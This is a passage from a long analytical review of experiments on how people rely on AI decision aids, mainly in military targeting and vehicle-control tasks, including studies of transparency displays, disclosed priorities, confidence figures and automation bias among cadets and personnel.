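where *X* is the features, *Y* the reward and *Z* the groups. The first term is how much the groups reveal about the reward, and the second is how much detail they keep about the features. A higher β produces coarser groups, which are easier to take in but describe the reward less accurately.

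More accurate explanations were associated with better rankings of the robot's priorities in both tasks, but with better knowledge of its behaviour only in the grid task. Sanneman and colleagues note that the explanations in the colour task used more complicated visualisations, which may be why. Whatever the cause, people can learn a system's priorities without becoming better at predicting its decisions. Even someone who ranks the priorities perfectly may predict decisions wrongly, because a ranking does not show how much weight each priority carries.

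### Showing the options a robot rejected

*Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning* (Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan, 2020) tested whether people could detect a bad choice by a robot that delivers packages inside a building. The robot picks the route that scores best on a weighted combination of arriving quickly, avoiding collisions and staying out of private areas.

The robot explains its choice by showing the user one to three routes that it rejected. For each of its aims, the software looks for a route that does better on that aim than the chosen route and that no other route beats on every aim. The robot then tells the user what the alternative would gain and lose, and that the gain was not worth the loss. For instance, it might say that it rejected a route that was 5 minutes shorter because the expected number of collisions would have been 0.4 higher. If the routes are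 otherwise equal, the user can work out that the robot treats one collision as worse than a 12.5-minute delay.

The researchers gave each participant a price list, such as $1 for every second of travel, to use as their own priorities. Participants then judged whether the robot's route was the best available by those prices. It was in half of the scenarios, and in the others the robot had used different prices. Everyone saw the route on a map with its expected time, collisions and intrusiveness, and about half of the participants also received the explanation. The analysis covers 99 people recruited online, who each made three judgements.

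The explanation multiplied the odds of a correct judgement by 3.8 (95 percent confidence interval 2.0 to 7.1). The table gives the researchers' model estimates as probabilities for a typical participant and scenario.

| | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's route fits the participant's priorities | 68% | 89% |
| Robot's route conflicts with them | 44% | 75% |

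Without an explanation, people missed more than half of the bad routes, even though they had the robot's figures and a calculator. They were also as confident about the bad routes as about the good ones. This is perhaps the best evidence that operators can benefit from seeing more than the decision and its expected results.

It is less clear that participants in Sukkerd and colleagues' study benefited from learning the robot's priorities, because the explanation also showed them other routes that they could evaluate themselves. If one was better than the robot's choice, they could tell that the robot had not chosen the best route without considering its reason for rejecting the alternative. Adding a group that saw the alternatives without the reasons would separate the two effects. The study also did not measure trust, and participants judged finished plans instead of predicting new ones.

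### Trusting a weapon's values

Heather Roff and David Danks argue that operators need to know more than what a weapon will do, both in a 2018 article, *Trust but Verify*, and in slides titled *How to (Not) Trust an Autonomous Weapons System*. They distinguish "thin" trust, which comes from knowing what something will do, from "thick" trust, which comes from knowing why. Thin trust is enough in familiar conditions, and it is all soldiers need in a rifle or a truck. But soldiers need thick trust in one another, because battles change quickly and training cannot cover every situation.

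Roff and Danks doubt that soldiers can have either thin or thick trust in autonomous weapons. They use the term for machines that adapt to new contexts and plan beyond their immediate goal, which excluded most weapons in service when they wrote. Such a weapon may do something new even in familiar conditions, which undermines thin trust. Thick trust is difficult because soldiers are unlikely to know the weapon's reasons, and ideas like belief and desire may not apply to a machine, especially one that learns. The result is a paradox in which more autonomy leads to less trust, at least in the near future.

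Disclosed priorities could give operators some of the reasons that the decisions alone don't show. A drone's weights explain its actions even if it has no desires, and more precisely than most soldiers could explain their own. The drone will also apply the same formula in a street it has never seen.

However, a list of priorities covers only what its designers thought of. Suppose the drone weighs harm to civilians against mission value, and an enemy soldier drops his rifle and raises his hands. He is no longer a lawful target, but he is not a civilian, so neither priority protects him. Soldiers can expect a comrade who respects the laws of war to hold fire even if nobody has discussed such a case. Thick trust is supposed to cover these unforeseen cases.

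Disclosing priorities also explains less when the system has learned its behaviour. When engineers program a drone with explicit weights for each priority, those weights produce its decisions. But if they train a neural network and then sum up its test results as "civilians first", the phrase only describes how the drone behaved in the tests. It may not hold in new conditions, where thick trust matters most.

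*Principles into Practice*, a British card on military ethics, is more optimistic. It applies Roff and Danks's distinction to British defence policy and calls transparency crucial for interpersonal trust because it helps operators understand how a weapon makes decisions. In the colour task, however, better information about the weights did not reliably help people foresee the robot's choices, so this benefit cannot be assumed.

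Perhaps a force can manage without thick trust if it is careful about where it uses a weapon. *Reliability standards for autonomous weapons* argues that unpredictability should limit how, when and where forces use such weapons, but doesn't justify a blanket conclusion about them. A navy might reasonably use a thinly trusted drone against warships in an empty stretch of sea, but the same reasoning would probably rule out using it in a crowded town.

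### Handlers instead of users

Roff and Danks suggest ways to build trust that forces might need to combine. Forces could give the weapon a specialised handler, as they do with military animals, train it with the whole unit, and change how they develop and buy weapons so that everyone understands them. Wood (2026) develops the idea of the handler in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, arguing that people in medicine and war should at first treat autonomous and opaque systems rather like dogs. Someone who works with such a system would be its handler, not its user, and would clearly be responsible for the results.

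Wood defines AI as the capacity to adapt while working with insufficient knowledge and resources. Wood argues that such systems will always be somewhat unpredictable, so where mistakes kill people, handlers need understanding and judgement as well as a list of dos and don'ts. Wood offers the comparison with dogs as an imperfect starting point. The eventual aim is for people to see these systems as collaborators.

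Wood also objects to treating trust as a single quantity, and counts Roff and Danks among those who simplify it. This seems a little unfair, since they distinguish two kinds of trust. Wood uses Malle and Ullman's distinction between performance trust and moral trust to point out that a targeting system that often holds fire to spare civilians is less reliable at striking but may be more ethical. Trust also depends on the mission. Peacekeepers might distrust a highly lethal drone that an army fighting another army would trust. A statement of priorities would help both groups judge whether the drone suited their purpose.

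Wood's argument is philosophical, and nobody appears to have tested it on weapon operators. It relies more on experience than on disclosure. A good handler learns when to hold a dog's lead even though the dog cannot state its priorities. A dog's temperament usually changes slowly, but a software update could change a drone's weight on civilian harm from 5 to 2 overnight. A handler with a year's experience might then predict the drone's behavior wrongly and with more confidence than a newcomer. However, every drone with the same software should weigh harm in the same way, so one handler's lessons could help hundreds of others.

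Disclosure would probably be most useful just after such an update. Handlers who were given the old and new weights would know to rehearse cases with ratios between 2 and 5, where the drone used to wait and now strikes. Without that notice, they would have to discover the change from the drone's strikes.

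## Do displays of reasoning and uncertainty improve reliance?

Most military experiments on what to show operators have tested combinations of the system's plan, the reasons for its advice, its forecast and its confidence. The system's priorities are sometimes included but almost never tested alone. The experiments cover unmanned vehicles, a convoy, a squad robot and a ship's navigation aid, none of which selects targets to attack. Unlike the studies of stated intentions, most of these experiments count how often people accept right and wrong advice.

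### A model of what to show

Much of this work follows the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency model, which Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory published in 2014. Situation awareness means perceiving what is around you, understanding it and predicting what will happen next. The model applies these steps to an operator's understanding of a machine, or "agent". *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) describes the model's three levels. Level 1 covers what the agent is trying to do, including its current state, goals and plan. Level 2 covers its reasoning. Level 3 covers what it expects to happen, including the likelihood of success and any uncertainty.

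At level 1, the drone in the earlier examples might display "Tracking vehicle 3, preparing to strike". Level 2 might add "Shape and heat match a tank, street appears empty", and level 3 might add "Strike likely to succeed, 10 percent risk to bystanders".

Priorities do not fit into a single level. "Protect civilians" is a goal, so it belongs at level 1, but how the drone trades civilian safety against the mission in a particular street is reasoning, which is level 2. A message such as "would strike if the risk were below 8 percent" is also partly a projection. Researchers have placed priorities at different levels. In a series of Australian experiments, the importance of speed, stealth and fuel counted as level 1 and appeared on every version of the display. In one of the US Army's convoy experiments, the display showed the weights with the reasons. A finding that level 2 information helps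 therefore does not show whether disclosing priorities helps.

### A squad robot and a team of vehicles

The Army's early work on a robotic squad member measured understanding and trust but not reliance. In *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member* (Boyce, Chen and colleagues, 2015), 45 students watched an icon of the robot move along a set path and answered questions about it. Each of three groups of 15 saw a different display. The simplest used coloured icons to show the state of the robot's battery, mechanics, communications and perception. The second added map zones where shelling, jamming or rough ground might be a problem, and zones where conditions were good. The third added the robot's expected condition at the end of the route and faded the zones that were uncertain.

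The middle group's average score on a trust questionnaire rose from 57.2 to 60.7 out of 77 during the session, while the averages in the other two groups fell by one or two points. This pattern was narrowly significant (p = .045), but no two groups differed significantly when compared directly, and a second trust scale showed no effect. The forecasts and uncertainty information did not measurably improve people's understanding. With 15 people per group, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit.

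As described, this display does not show the robot's current priority. If the robot drove through a shelling zone, a viewer could not tell whether it was saving time or had no better route. The robotic mule described earlier did display its priority, but only together with other information, so neither design isolates the effect of disclosing a priority.

Mercado and colleagues (2016) studied people who managed several unmanned vehicles with an agent's advice. According to *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), greater transparency in that experiment made people use the advice more accurately and trust the agent more, without slowing them down or adding to their workload. The displays also showed uncertainty about the environment, such as how fog might affect a vehicle's speed. The result encouraged later researchers, many of whom adopted similar tasks.

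### The convoy experiments

In two experiments, Wright and colleagues showed how much can depend on a single line of text. Participants supervised a simulated convoy of their own vehicle, an unmanned ground vehicle and a drone. Over three half-hour missions, an agent called RoboLeader suggested 18 detours, 6 of them wrong. Participants also received messages from a commander, who sometimes reported that a danger on the original route had cleared. Meanwhile, they watched camera feeds for threats and answered questions about their surroundings.

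In the first experiment, one group saw only the suggestion, a second also saw the reason for it, and a third saw the reason and the age of the information behind it, for example four hours. In the second experiment, the map showed hazards on the proposed detour as well as on the original route. The reasons were also longer and covered every hazard on both routes and how much weight each had in the suggestion. Each experiment had 60 participants, recruited through a university, with 20 in each group. The table gives the group averages. Sensitivity is the d-prime measure introduced earlier, calculated from those averages.

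| | Wrong advice accepted (of 6) | Right advice rejected (of 12) | Correct decisions (of 18) | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hazards shown on original route only** | | | | |
| Suggestion only | 3.25 | 0.85 | 14.1 | 1.4 |
| With reason | 1.14 | 1.10 | 15.7 | 2.2 |
| With reason and age | 2.65 | 0.75 | 14.7 | 1.7 |
| **Hazards shown on both routes** | | | | |
| Suggestion only | 1.00 | 3.75 | 13.2 | 1.5 |
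| With reasons and weights | 0.90 | 3.80 | 13.3 | 1.5 |
| With reasons, weights and age | 1.50 | 3.10 | 13.4 | 1.3 |

In the first experiment, people accepted about two thirds fewer wrong suggestions when RoboLeader gave a reason, and they rejected hardly any more of the right ones. The reason presumably gave them something to check. If RoboLeader proposed a detour because of fog and the commander had just reported that the fog had lifted, the mistake was obvious. Without the reason, people had to work out which hazard RoboLeader was responding to.

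Also showing the age of the information undid most of this gain. Older reports are more likely to be out of date, but the message did not indicate how much the age mattered. Wright and colleagues think this ambiguity led people to defer to the agent. Consistent with that explanation, people who saw both the reason and the age noticed more of their surroundings and reported less time pressure and frustration than those who saw only the reason. They may have stopped working on the route decisions and turned to their other tasks.

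Trust ratings would have misled a designer, because the group that made the best decisions trusted the agent least. On a scale from 12 to 84, average trust was 58.6 without reasons, 54.4 with reasons, and 61.6 with reasons and the age. Only the difference between the last two groups was statistically significant.

In the second experiment, the displays did not significantly change how much wrong advice people accepted. This is the closest the Army's convoy work came to testing disclosed priorities, because the messages included the agent's weights. But it is a weak test because no group saw the reasons without the weights, and the map already showed everyone the hazards that the reasons described. The longer messages may only have repeated what people could see. People also took longer to accept right advice when reasons came with it.

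The fuller map also made people more cautious. Those who saw only the suggestion accepted far less wrong advice than their counterparts in the first experiment, which looks like a cure for complacency. But they also rejected about four times as much right advice, and their sensitivity was almost the same. (The comparison is rough, because the second task was different and probably harder.)

### More agreement, but no more errors caught

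Monica Tatasciore, Shayne Loft and colleagues at the University of Western Australia have since run a series of experiments on one task, designed in consultation with Australian defence scientists. On each mission, a person chooses which of two unmanned vehicles should search an area. The better choice depends on how quickly each vehicle would arrive, how easily others could discover it and how much fuel it would use. The weight given to each factor changes between missions. Speed might count for 80 percent on one mission, and the other two factors for 10 percent each. Route conditions such as rain or traffic also alter the figures for each vehicle.

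A program called the Recommender advises on which vehicle to send. The basic display shows the weights. The fuller display also marks which vehicle the program rated higher on each criterion, and its bar charts show which conditions the program included and how much it added or subtracted for each.

In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, 131 students each made 200 choices with a Recommender that was right 75 percent of the time. With the fuller display, they accepted more correct advice but did not reject more wrong advice. They also decided faster and reported less workload and more trust. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) combined six of the group's experiments and found the same pattern. Sensitivity rose only because people accepted more correct advice.

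In one of those experiments, with 73 students, the Recommender was right 80 percent of the time, and the fuller display raised acceptance of right advice from 88 to 92 percent. Per 100 recommendations, people correctly accepted about 74 instead of 70, with no reliable change in how often they caught the 20 errors. A strike adviser with a similar effect would help its operator hit a few more proper targets without preventing more mistaken strikes. A higher d-prime alone would not show this, because d-prime rises when people either accept more right advice or reject more wrong advice.

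The fuller display contained the evidence needed to catch errors. If the Recommender had overlooked rain, the rain symbol was missing from its chart. But the chart also showed the wrong total, and it might have a green border around the wrong vehicle's bar. People could find the mistake by comparing the chart with the map, though if they only glanced at the borders, the chart's detail could persuade them to accept the wrong choice.

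To encourage checking, Tatasciore and colleagues let people choose when to see the fuller display, expecting them to study information more carefully if they had asked for it. Participants chose it on only 39 percent of missions in one experiment and 43 percent in another, although it took no extra time or screen space. In the second experiment, 21 of 88 people never opened it. People asked for it more often on missions they found difficult, but not on those where a mistake would cost them more of their bonus. Having the choice did not make their decisions more accurate. An operator who could call up a weapon's reasons might likewise leave them unopened when a decision looked easy but was about to go wrong.

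Another idea is to give people the information without the recommendation, so that they have to think for themselves. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025) tested this with 142 students in *Deciphering Automation Transparency*. Without a recommendation, people were slightly better at judging whether the displayed information was accurate (94 percent against 93), but they chose the right vehicle less often (85 percent against 89). The extra information significantly improved their choices only when a recommendation came with it, but a direct test of whether the benefit differed between the two conditions was not significant (p = .28). Still, the experiment gives no reason to think that hiding the recommendation leads to better decisions.

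### Telling people what an aid weighs

Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025) came closer to disclosing priorities in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, a study of ship navigation. Seventy-two students steered a simulated ship to avoid collisions, with advice from a program called Caskade. The program weighed safety, efficiency and, unlike an earlier version, the collision regulations, which favour turning right to pass behind the other ship. Before starting, the students learned which three factors the program considered, but not how it scored them.

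People followed correct advice to turn left, against the usual rule, 61 percent of the time, up from 48 percent in the earlier study. They followed wrong advice 68 percent of the time, down from 85 percent. Knowing that the program had considered the rule may have reassured people when it recommended breaking it. But these were separate studies, and the program had changed along with the instructions. A group that used the new program without the explanation would have shown how much the explanation contributed.

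Knowing which factors the program used did little to help people tell good advice from bad. They accepted 72 percent of correct advice to turn and 68 percent of wrong advice, a sensitivity of about 0.1.

### When confidence figures help

In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, participants who were told how confident the Recommender was did no better overall than those who weren't, even when they also had the fuller display to check its advice against. About half of the participants were told on each mission whether it was "highly" or "somewhat" confident, which they knew from training meant 90 or 60 percent. A confidence figure should help operators decide which recommendations to check. When confidence was lower, these participants took longer, but they rejected more right advice as well as more wrong advice.

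Pharmer and colleagues also found no benefit in a second experiment, with 56 students. Half of the students saw a confidence figure beside each recommendation to turn. They accepted 61 percent of the wrong advice, compared with 51 percent among those without the figure, a difference that could be due to chance. The figures were a poor guide because they varied much less than Caskade's actual reliability. Caskade was right 59 percent of the time when it displayed 65 to 69 percent, and always right when it displayed 75 to 80 percent.

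Even an accurate figure is useful only if it changes what the operator should do. For someone with no other evidence, the rule given earlier for accepting a recommendation reduces to

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *M*),

where *p* is the probability that the advice is right, *C* is the cost of a mistaken strike and *M* is the cost of missing a proper target. If the two costs are equal, the threshold is 50 percent. Advice at 60 percent is then still worth following, as is advice at 90 percent, so the labels in the Australian experiment gave people little reason to change their default choice.

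McGuirl and Sarter (2006) studied pilots who used a decision aid to deal with ice on their aircraft. Pilots who saw the aid's current confidence were less prone to automation bias than those who knew only its overall reliability. Many of them always rejected low-confidence advice. This worked well on average, since such advice was right only 25 percent of the time, but it meant they also rejected the advice when it was right.

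With weapons, the two kinds of mistake are unlikely to be equally bad. If a mistaken strike is four times as bad as a missed target, the threshold for striking is 80 percent confidence, so the operator should accept a strike recommendation at 90 percent and reject one at 60 percent. Confidence figures might therefore be more useful for strikes than the laboratory results suggest, as long as they are accurate and the force has decided how bad each mistake is.

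### Time pressure and workload

Adding detail to a display can make it faster to use. In Gegoff and colleagues' experiment, people took 14.2 seconds to reach a correct decision without any extra information, 19.9 seconds with charts that showed only the Recommender's final scores, and 15.7 seconds with charts that also showed how it had reached them. They also rated the more detailed charts as less work. Gegoff and colleagues credit the simple symbols. It may also be easier to check a total when its parts are visible than to work out the parts from the total.

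Tatasciore and Loft studied the vehicle task under time pressure in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*. Tatasciore and colleagues conclude from their group's work, however, that a fuller display does not appear to offset the accuracy people lose when time is short or when they have a second task. The display can improve decisions with or without time pressure, but operators can still perform worse when they are rushed.

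Participants in the laboratory tasks also had fairly generous time limits. The Australian experiments described above mostly allowed 24 to 30 seconds per decision, and Gegoff and colleagues allowed 60. In the convoy experiments, the simulation paused once a participant had acknowledged a suggestion, so reading the reasons did not endanger the convoy. An Aegis crew facing a supersonic missile would have no such pause. Reasons that help someone choose a search vehicle in 15 seconds could be useless or distracting to someone with only three seconds to decide.

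Workload ratings need careful interpretation for a similar reason. Lower workload may mean that a display has made checking easier, as Gegoff and colleagues' detailed charts perhaps did. It may also mean that people have stopped checking, which is how Wright and colleagues explain why participants who saw the age of the information were relaxed. Researchers can distinguish these two possibilities only by counting the errors people catch.

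### What makes errors easier to catch

The wider research is more favourable to transparency than the Australian results on wrong advice. Pharmer and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues that found a large average benefit for accuracy and a medium one for speed. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* reports that studies of experienced operators in realistic settings, including ship navigation and nuclear power plants, have also generally found better performance with transparency. Those studies matter because nearly all the participants in the experiments described here were students who had learned the task that day. But an average gain in accuracy can come entirely from people accepting correct advice more often, as it did in the Australian experiments.

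Displays of reasoning and uncertainty seem to help more when the system errs more often. In an earlier experiment by Gegoff and colleagues, people knew how reliable the automation was before each block of missions. With the less reliable automation, a fuller display helped them reject wrong advice and made them less likely to reject right advice. With the more reliable automation, it did not help them catch errors, perhaps because they saw little point in looking for them. The convoy results fit this pattern, since RoboLeader was wrong a third of the time and a short reason helped a great deal. This is a problem for weapons, because a force should field only systems that seldom make mistakes, and operators may then have little incentive to read the reasons when a system does make one.

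Operators also need independent information to compare with the system's reasons. The convoy participants had the commander's messages, and the Australian students had a map that showed every relevant condition. A drone operator may have only the drone's own camera and sensors. If the drone reports "street appears empty" because its camera cannot see under the market awnings, the operator sees the same empty street on the screen, and the stated reason makes a mistaken strike look better supported than it is.

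In the convoy and Australian experiments, the system's errors came from outdated facts, overlooked conditions or faulty sums, never from wrong priorities. If a drone identified everything correctly but gave too little weight to bystanders, its chart would have no missing symbols or arithmetic errors. Its operator would have to notice that the weight was too low, and these experiments did not test whether people would.

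## How do military personnel respond to AI targeting advice in experiments?

Legal scholars writing about AI in targeting often expect officers to approve whatever the software recommends. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, examine how cognitive bias, system error and speed can distort human oversight. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, objects that scholars often assert automation bias in targeting without evidence and tend to overlook research that finds algorithm aversion in high-stakes decisions.

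Researchers have since tested soldiers and officer cadets on simulated decisions about whom to shoot or strike. All of the experiments concern decision-support systems. The results seem to conflict. Israeli personnel trusted software less than human officers, American cadets treated the two alike, and Australian cadets seemed to ignore the software. In another study, civilians mostly deferred to a robot whose advice was random.

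### Advice from software and advice from people

Shandler, Gross and Shereshevsky (2026), in *Black Box Warfare*, ran the largest of these studies, with 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments. They replicated the interface and functions of a real targeting system and asked participants to judge proposed strikes. In the basic comparison, described in the University of Haifa's project plan, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, participants assess intelligence about a target that comes from either an AI or human analysts. The plan left open which source they would favour. Participants might see AI as more objective, but they might also worry about its limitations and about who would answer for its mistakes.

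Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from AI. The difference was clearest when the strike would cause a lot of harm to civilians and their property, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. Shereshevsky says the team found no evidence of automation bias, but cautions that this is a single study with clear limits.

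Whether this was algorithm aversion or good calibration depends on how accurate each source is. If the software is worse than an intelligence officer at judging whether a family is still living in a building, personnel are right to approve fewer of the strikes it recommends.

The finding of no automation bias has a similar limit. Comparing approval rates shows whether people defer more to software than to a colleague, but they may defer too much to both. If officers approved 70 percent of mistaken strikes proposed by a colleague and 60 percent of those proposed by software, they would seem averse to the software even though they approved most of its mistaken strikes.

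In two American studies, military cadets showed no preference for human advisers. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point were asked to identify aircraft. They changed their answer in 6.5 percent of trials after advice from an AI and in 6.1 percent after advice from a human analyst, a difference that could easily be chance. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 cadets worked for three months with either a robot or a human assistant and then faced a choice between the lives of soldiers and civilians. The assistant's advice changed the answers of 49 percent of those with a robot and 48 percent of those with a human.

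The aircraft task involved no decision to fire, which may be why the source of the advice mattered so little. This can't explain the other American result, because the dilemma in that experiment involved millions of hypothetical deaths. But those cadets already knew their assistant well. People may be warier of software that is new to them, in which case some of the difference in the Israeli experiment would fade with use.

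### Does more detail improve judgement?

According to the abstract reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), "explainable AI" features reduced aversion and led to more thoughtful evaluations of the software's recommendations. These findings don't establish that judgement improved, because a smaller gap between human and AI advice could accompany either better or worse decisions.

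Suppose the software recommends 100 strikes, of which 70 are proper by some agreed standard and 30 are not. Officers approve 60 of them, 50 proper and 10 improper. When human analysts recommend the same 100 strikes, officers approve 70. Giving officers more detail then raises their approval of the software's strikes to 70 as well. The table shows two ways this could happen.

| | Proper strikes approved (of 70) | Improper strikes approved (of 30) | Sensitivity (d-prime) |
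|---|---|---|---|
| Without detail | 50 | 10 | 1.0 |
| With detail, if it helps officers judge | 60 | 10 | 1.5 |
| With detail, if it only reassures them | 50 | 20 | 0.1 |

The gap could also close because officers become more critical of the human analysts' strikes and approve fewer of them. To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to include clearly improper strikes, such as one based on a wrong address, and count how many of those strikes officers approve with and without the detail. The vehicle experiments by Tatasciore and colleagues are a reason for caution, because a fuller display led people to accept more correct advice but did not help them reject more wrong advice.

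Whether the extra approvals are sound matters more with software because it can propose many more strikes. Shereshevsky gives the example of a human-led process that finds one hundred legitimate targets a year and an AI system that generates fifty a day. At those rates, raising the approval rate by five percentage points would add five strikes a year in the first case and about 900 in the second. Shereshevsky argues that even if all of these strikes were lawful, they could cause far more destruction, because the laws of war permit attacks on lawful targets but do not require them, and armed forces have often held back partly because they lacked the capacity to do more.

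### How often wrong advice gets through

Kahn and colleagues' experiment comes closer to measuring calibration, because each aircraft had a correct identification. Participants decided whether each one was friendly or hostile from the taper of its wings and the shape of its wing tips and tail. After five practice trials with feedback, they did ten more with a time limit of 10 or 7 seconds and parts of the aircraft obscured. They gave a first answer, usually received advice, and then kept or changed their answer. The adviser was either an AI or a human analyst, and the instructions described it as either extensively tested or still in testing.

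The 236 cadets took part in May 2025. Kahn and colleagues compared them with 702 members of the public, all aged 25 or under and with some university education. These civilians came from an experiment that Horowitz and Kahn had run in 2022 with 9,000 adults in nine countries, namely the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Sweden, Australia, Japan, South Korea, China and Russia. (The Chinese and Russian samples covered only urban adults.)

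Cadets followed incorrect AI advice in 3.9 percent of trials and civilians in 9.0 percent. Based on the underlying counts, these percentages appear to understate the problem.

| Easier trials with AI advice | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Number of trials | 516 | 1,592 |
| Changed to a wrong answer on the AI's advice | 20 | 143 |
| Share of the trials above | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated share of trials with wrong advice | 8.3% | 18.2% |
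| Counted as "algorithm aversion" | 229 | 718 |
| Share of the trials above | 44.4% | 45.1% |

Each cadet did five easier trials, and four of the nine experimental conditions involved an AI, so about 524 easier trials should have included AI advice. The reported 516 is close to that, so it must include trials in which the advice was right and could not have misled anyone. Kahn and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to the wrong-advice trials alone. Its estimates are about twice as high, at 8.3 percent for cadets (95 percent confidence interval 4.4 to 12.1) and 18.2 percent for civilians (15.0 to 21.3), though cadets still did much better than civilians. These figures include people who had already misidentified the aircraft before they saw the wrong advice, and so had no correct answer to abandon. The share who gave way must be higher among people who started out right.

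Kahn and colleagues' finding that aversion was much more common than automation bias has little support. The paper codes advice as followed only if the person switched to it, and counts every other response to correct advice as aversion. If half of the cadets' trials had correct advice, 229 of about 258 such trials count as aversion. It is far more likely that this count includes cadets who had the right answer from the start and kept it than that cadets rejected nearly nine in ten correct recommendations, since they identified 77 percent of the practice aircraft correctly. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's first answer.

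If the count includes people who already agreed, the remaining trials give a rough idea of whether the advice helped. Cadets switched to the right answer about 29 times and to the wrong one 20 times, while civilians did so about 78 and 143 times. By this estimate, an adviser that was right half the time left the cadets roughly as accurate as before and made the civilians less accurate.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that the cadets did better because of military training and education about AI, but say they cannot prove it. The cadets also differed from the civilians in other ways. They all attended one American academy, 72 percent of them were men (against 43 percent of the civilians), and they took the test three years after the civilians did. They were also better at the task. The civilians identified only 52 percent of the practice aircraft correctly, about what guessing would achieve,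 and someone who is guessing has little reason to resist advice. The cadets' advantage remains after the analysis adjusts for practice scores, age, sex and knowledge of AI. However, a person's background in AI did not predict how often they followed wrong advice, which is some evidence against the idea that learning about AI made the difference.

In the nine-country experiment, people who knew a little about AI were apparently more likely to over-rely on it than people who knew more, a pattern that Kahn and colleagues compare to the overconfidence of beginners. But only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both questions about AI correctly, so very few of them were well informed by that test.

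Cadets switched their answers in 8.5 percent of trials when the adviser was described as "extensively tested" and 4.6 percent when it was still in testing. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of good calibration. These figures combine trials with human and AI advisers, and they count every switch, including those for the worse. They may also be too low, because the paper's text gives overall rates of 6.5 percent for cadets and 11.6 percent for civilians, while its summary tables give 14 and 23 percent. In both versions, cadets switched a little over half as often as civilians.

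The cadets' response to the test record was sensible, because a tested system usually deserves more trust. In this experiment, though, the adviser was equally accurate however it was described, so cadets who relied more on the "tested" adviser were responding to a description that could not help them judge whether a particular answer was right. A description of a system's priorities could also increase reliance without helping operators judge its answers.

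### A robot that advised at random

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reported much more deference. In the first experiment, 135 people acted as drone operators. In each of 12 trials, they saw eight aerial images for about two thirds of a second each, half marked with an enemy symbol and half with a civilian one. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried. A humanlike robot, either in the room or projected on a screen, agreed or disagreed with them at random. They then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The researchers reminded them that mistakes could kill children, and never told them whether they had been right.

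When the robot disagreed, people reversed their identification 58 percent of the time and their decision about whether to kill 62 percent of the time. Their first answers were right in 72 percent of trials, but only 54 percent of their answers were right after a disagreement. The robot had told them that it could make mistakes and that the decision was theirs. In a second experiment, with virtual robots that varied in how human they looked, people also deferred to the robot in most cases, and slightly more often to the most humanlike robot than to the least.

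These averages allow a rough estimate of how well people told good advice from bad. When the robot disagreed with them, they accepted its answer about 72 percent of the time if it was right and about 53 percent of the time if it was wrong. That gives a d-prime of about 0.5, close to the 0.4 for the people in Berger and colleagues' datasets, who mostly kept their own answers when an AI disagreed. The two groups were about equally bad at telling right advice from wrong, but the people advised by the robot accepted both kinds more readily.

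Following the robot may have been sensible, because participants were unsure of their own answers and the advice came from a machine built to process images. The advice was worthless, but they had no way to find that out. Their average confidence was 55 on a scale from 0 to 100, and those who reversed their answers had been less confident (49) than those who kept them (66). Holbrook and colleagues say that their task was not a model of how armed forces identify targets, but the experiment does show that people will accept a machine's judgement about killing without any evidence that the machine is good at it.

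Participants who thought the robot more intelligent deferred to it more often. When the robot's advice differed from their choice, participants were also more willing to reverse a decision to kill than a decision not to. The odds that they changed their decision about firing were about twice as high if they had first identified the target as an enemy. This fits the Israeli finding that personnel were most reluctant to follow the software's recommendations when a strike would harm many civilians.

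### Labels that made no measurable difference

In a study for the Australian Army, software labels had no statistically significant effect on decisions to shoot. Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues tested 81 officer cadets in 2024 for *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*. Each cadet played a gunner who protects soldiers on a reconnaissance mission by controlling a weapon from a shelter 500 metres away. In 12 video clips of about 20 seconds each, a stranger appeared with a weapon, a camera or a phone, and the cadet could click a mouse to fire. Some clips had labels like those of Athena AI, a commercial system that draws boxes around objects and names them. Some of the labels were wrong. The rules of engagement required positive identification of hostile intent, so the right decision was to shoot people with weapons and spare the others.

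In the first round, with 54 cadets and clear footage, 78.6 percent of decisions were right with correct labels, 78.2 percent without labels and 75.9 percent with incorrect ones. The researchers suspected that the clips were too easy, so they darkened and blurred them for another 27 cadets. Decisions got worse, but labels still had no significant effect. The cadets did best with incorrect labels (72.2 percent) and worst with none (66.7 percent), but the difference is probably due to chance.

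In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues use these experiments to question an assumption shared by both sides of the ethical debate, that soldiers will pay attention to such tools. Optimists expect the tools to reduce mistakes, while pessimists expect them to erode soldiers' judgement. The cadets seem to have trusted their own eyes instead. They already knew that labels could be wrong, and many said they stopped trusting the AI after its first mistake.

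This is weaker evidence that the labels had no effect than it may seem. Even in the larger round, a label could have raised or lowered the odds of a right decision by about half without the difference being statistically significant. The cadets' accounts also suggest some influence. When the footage was blurred, cadets said in 38 percent of their answers about correct labels that the labels had helped, and in 45 percent of their answers about incorrect labels that the labels had done harm.

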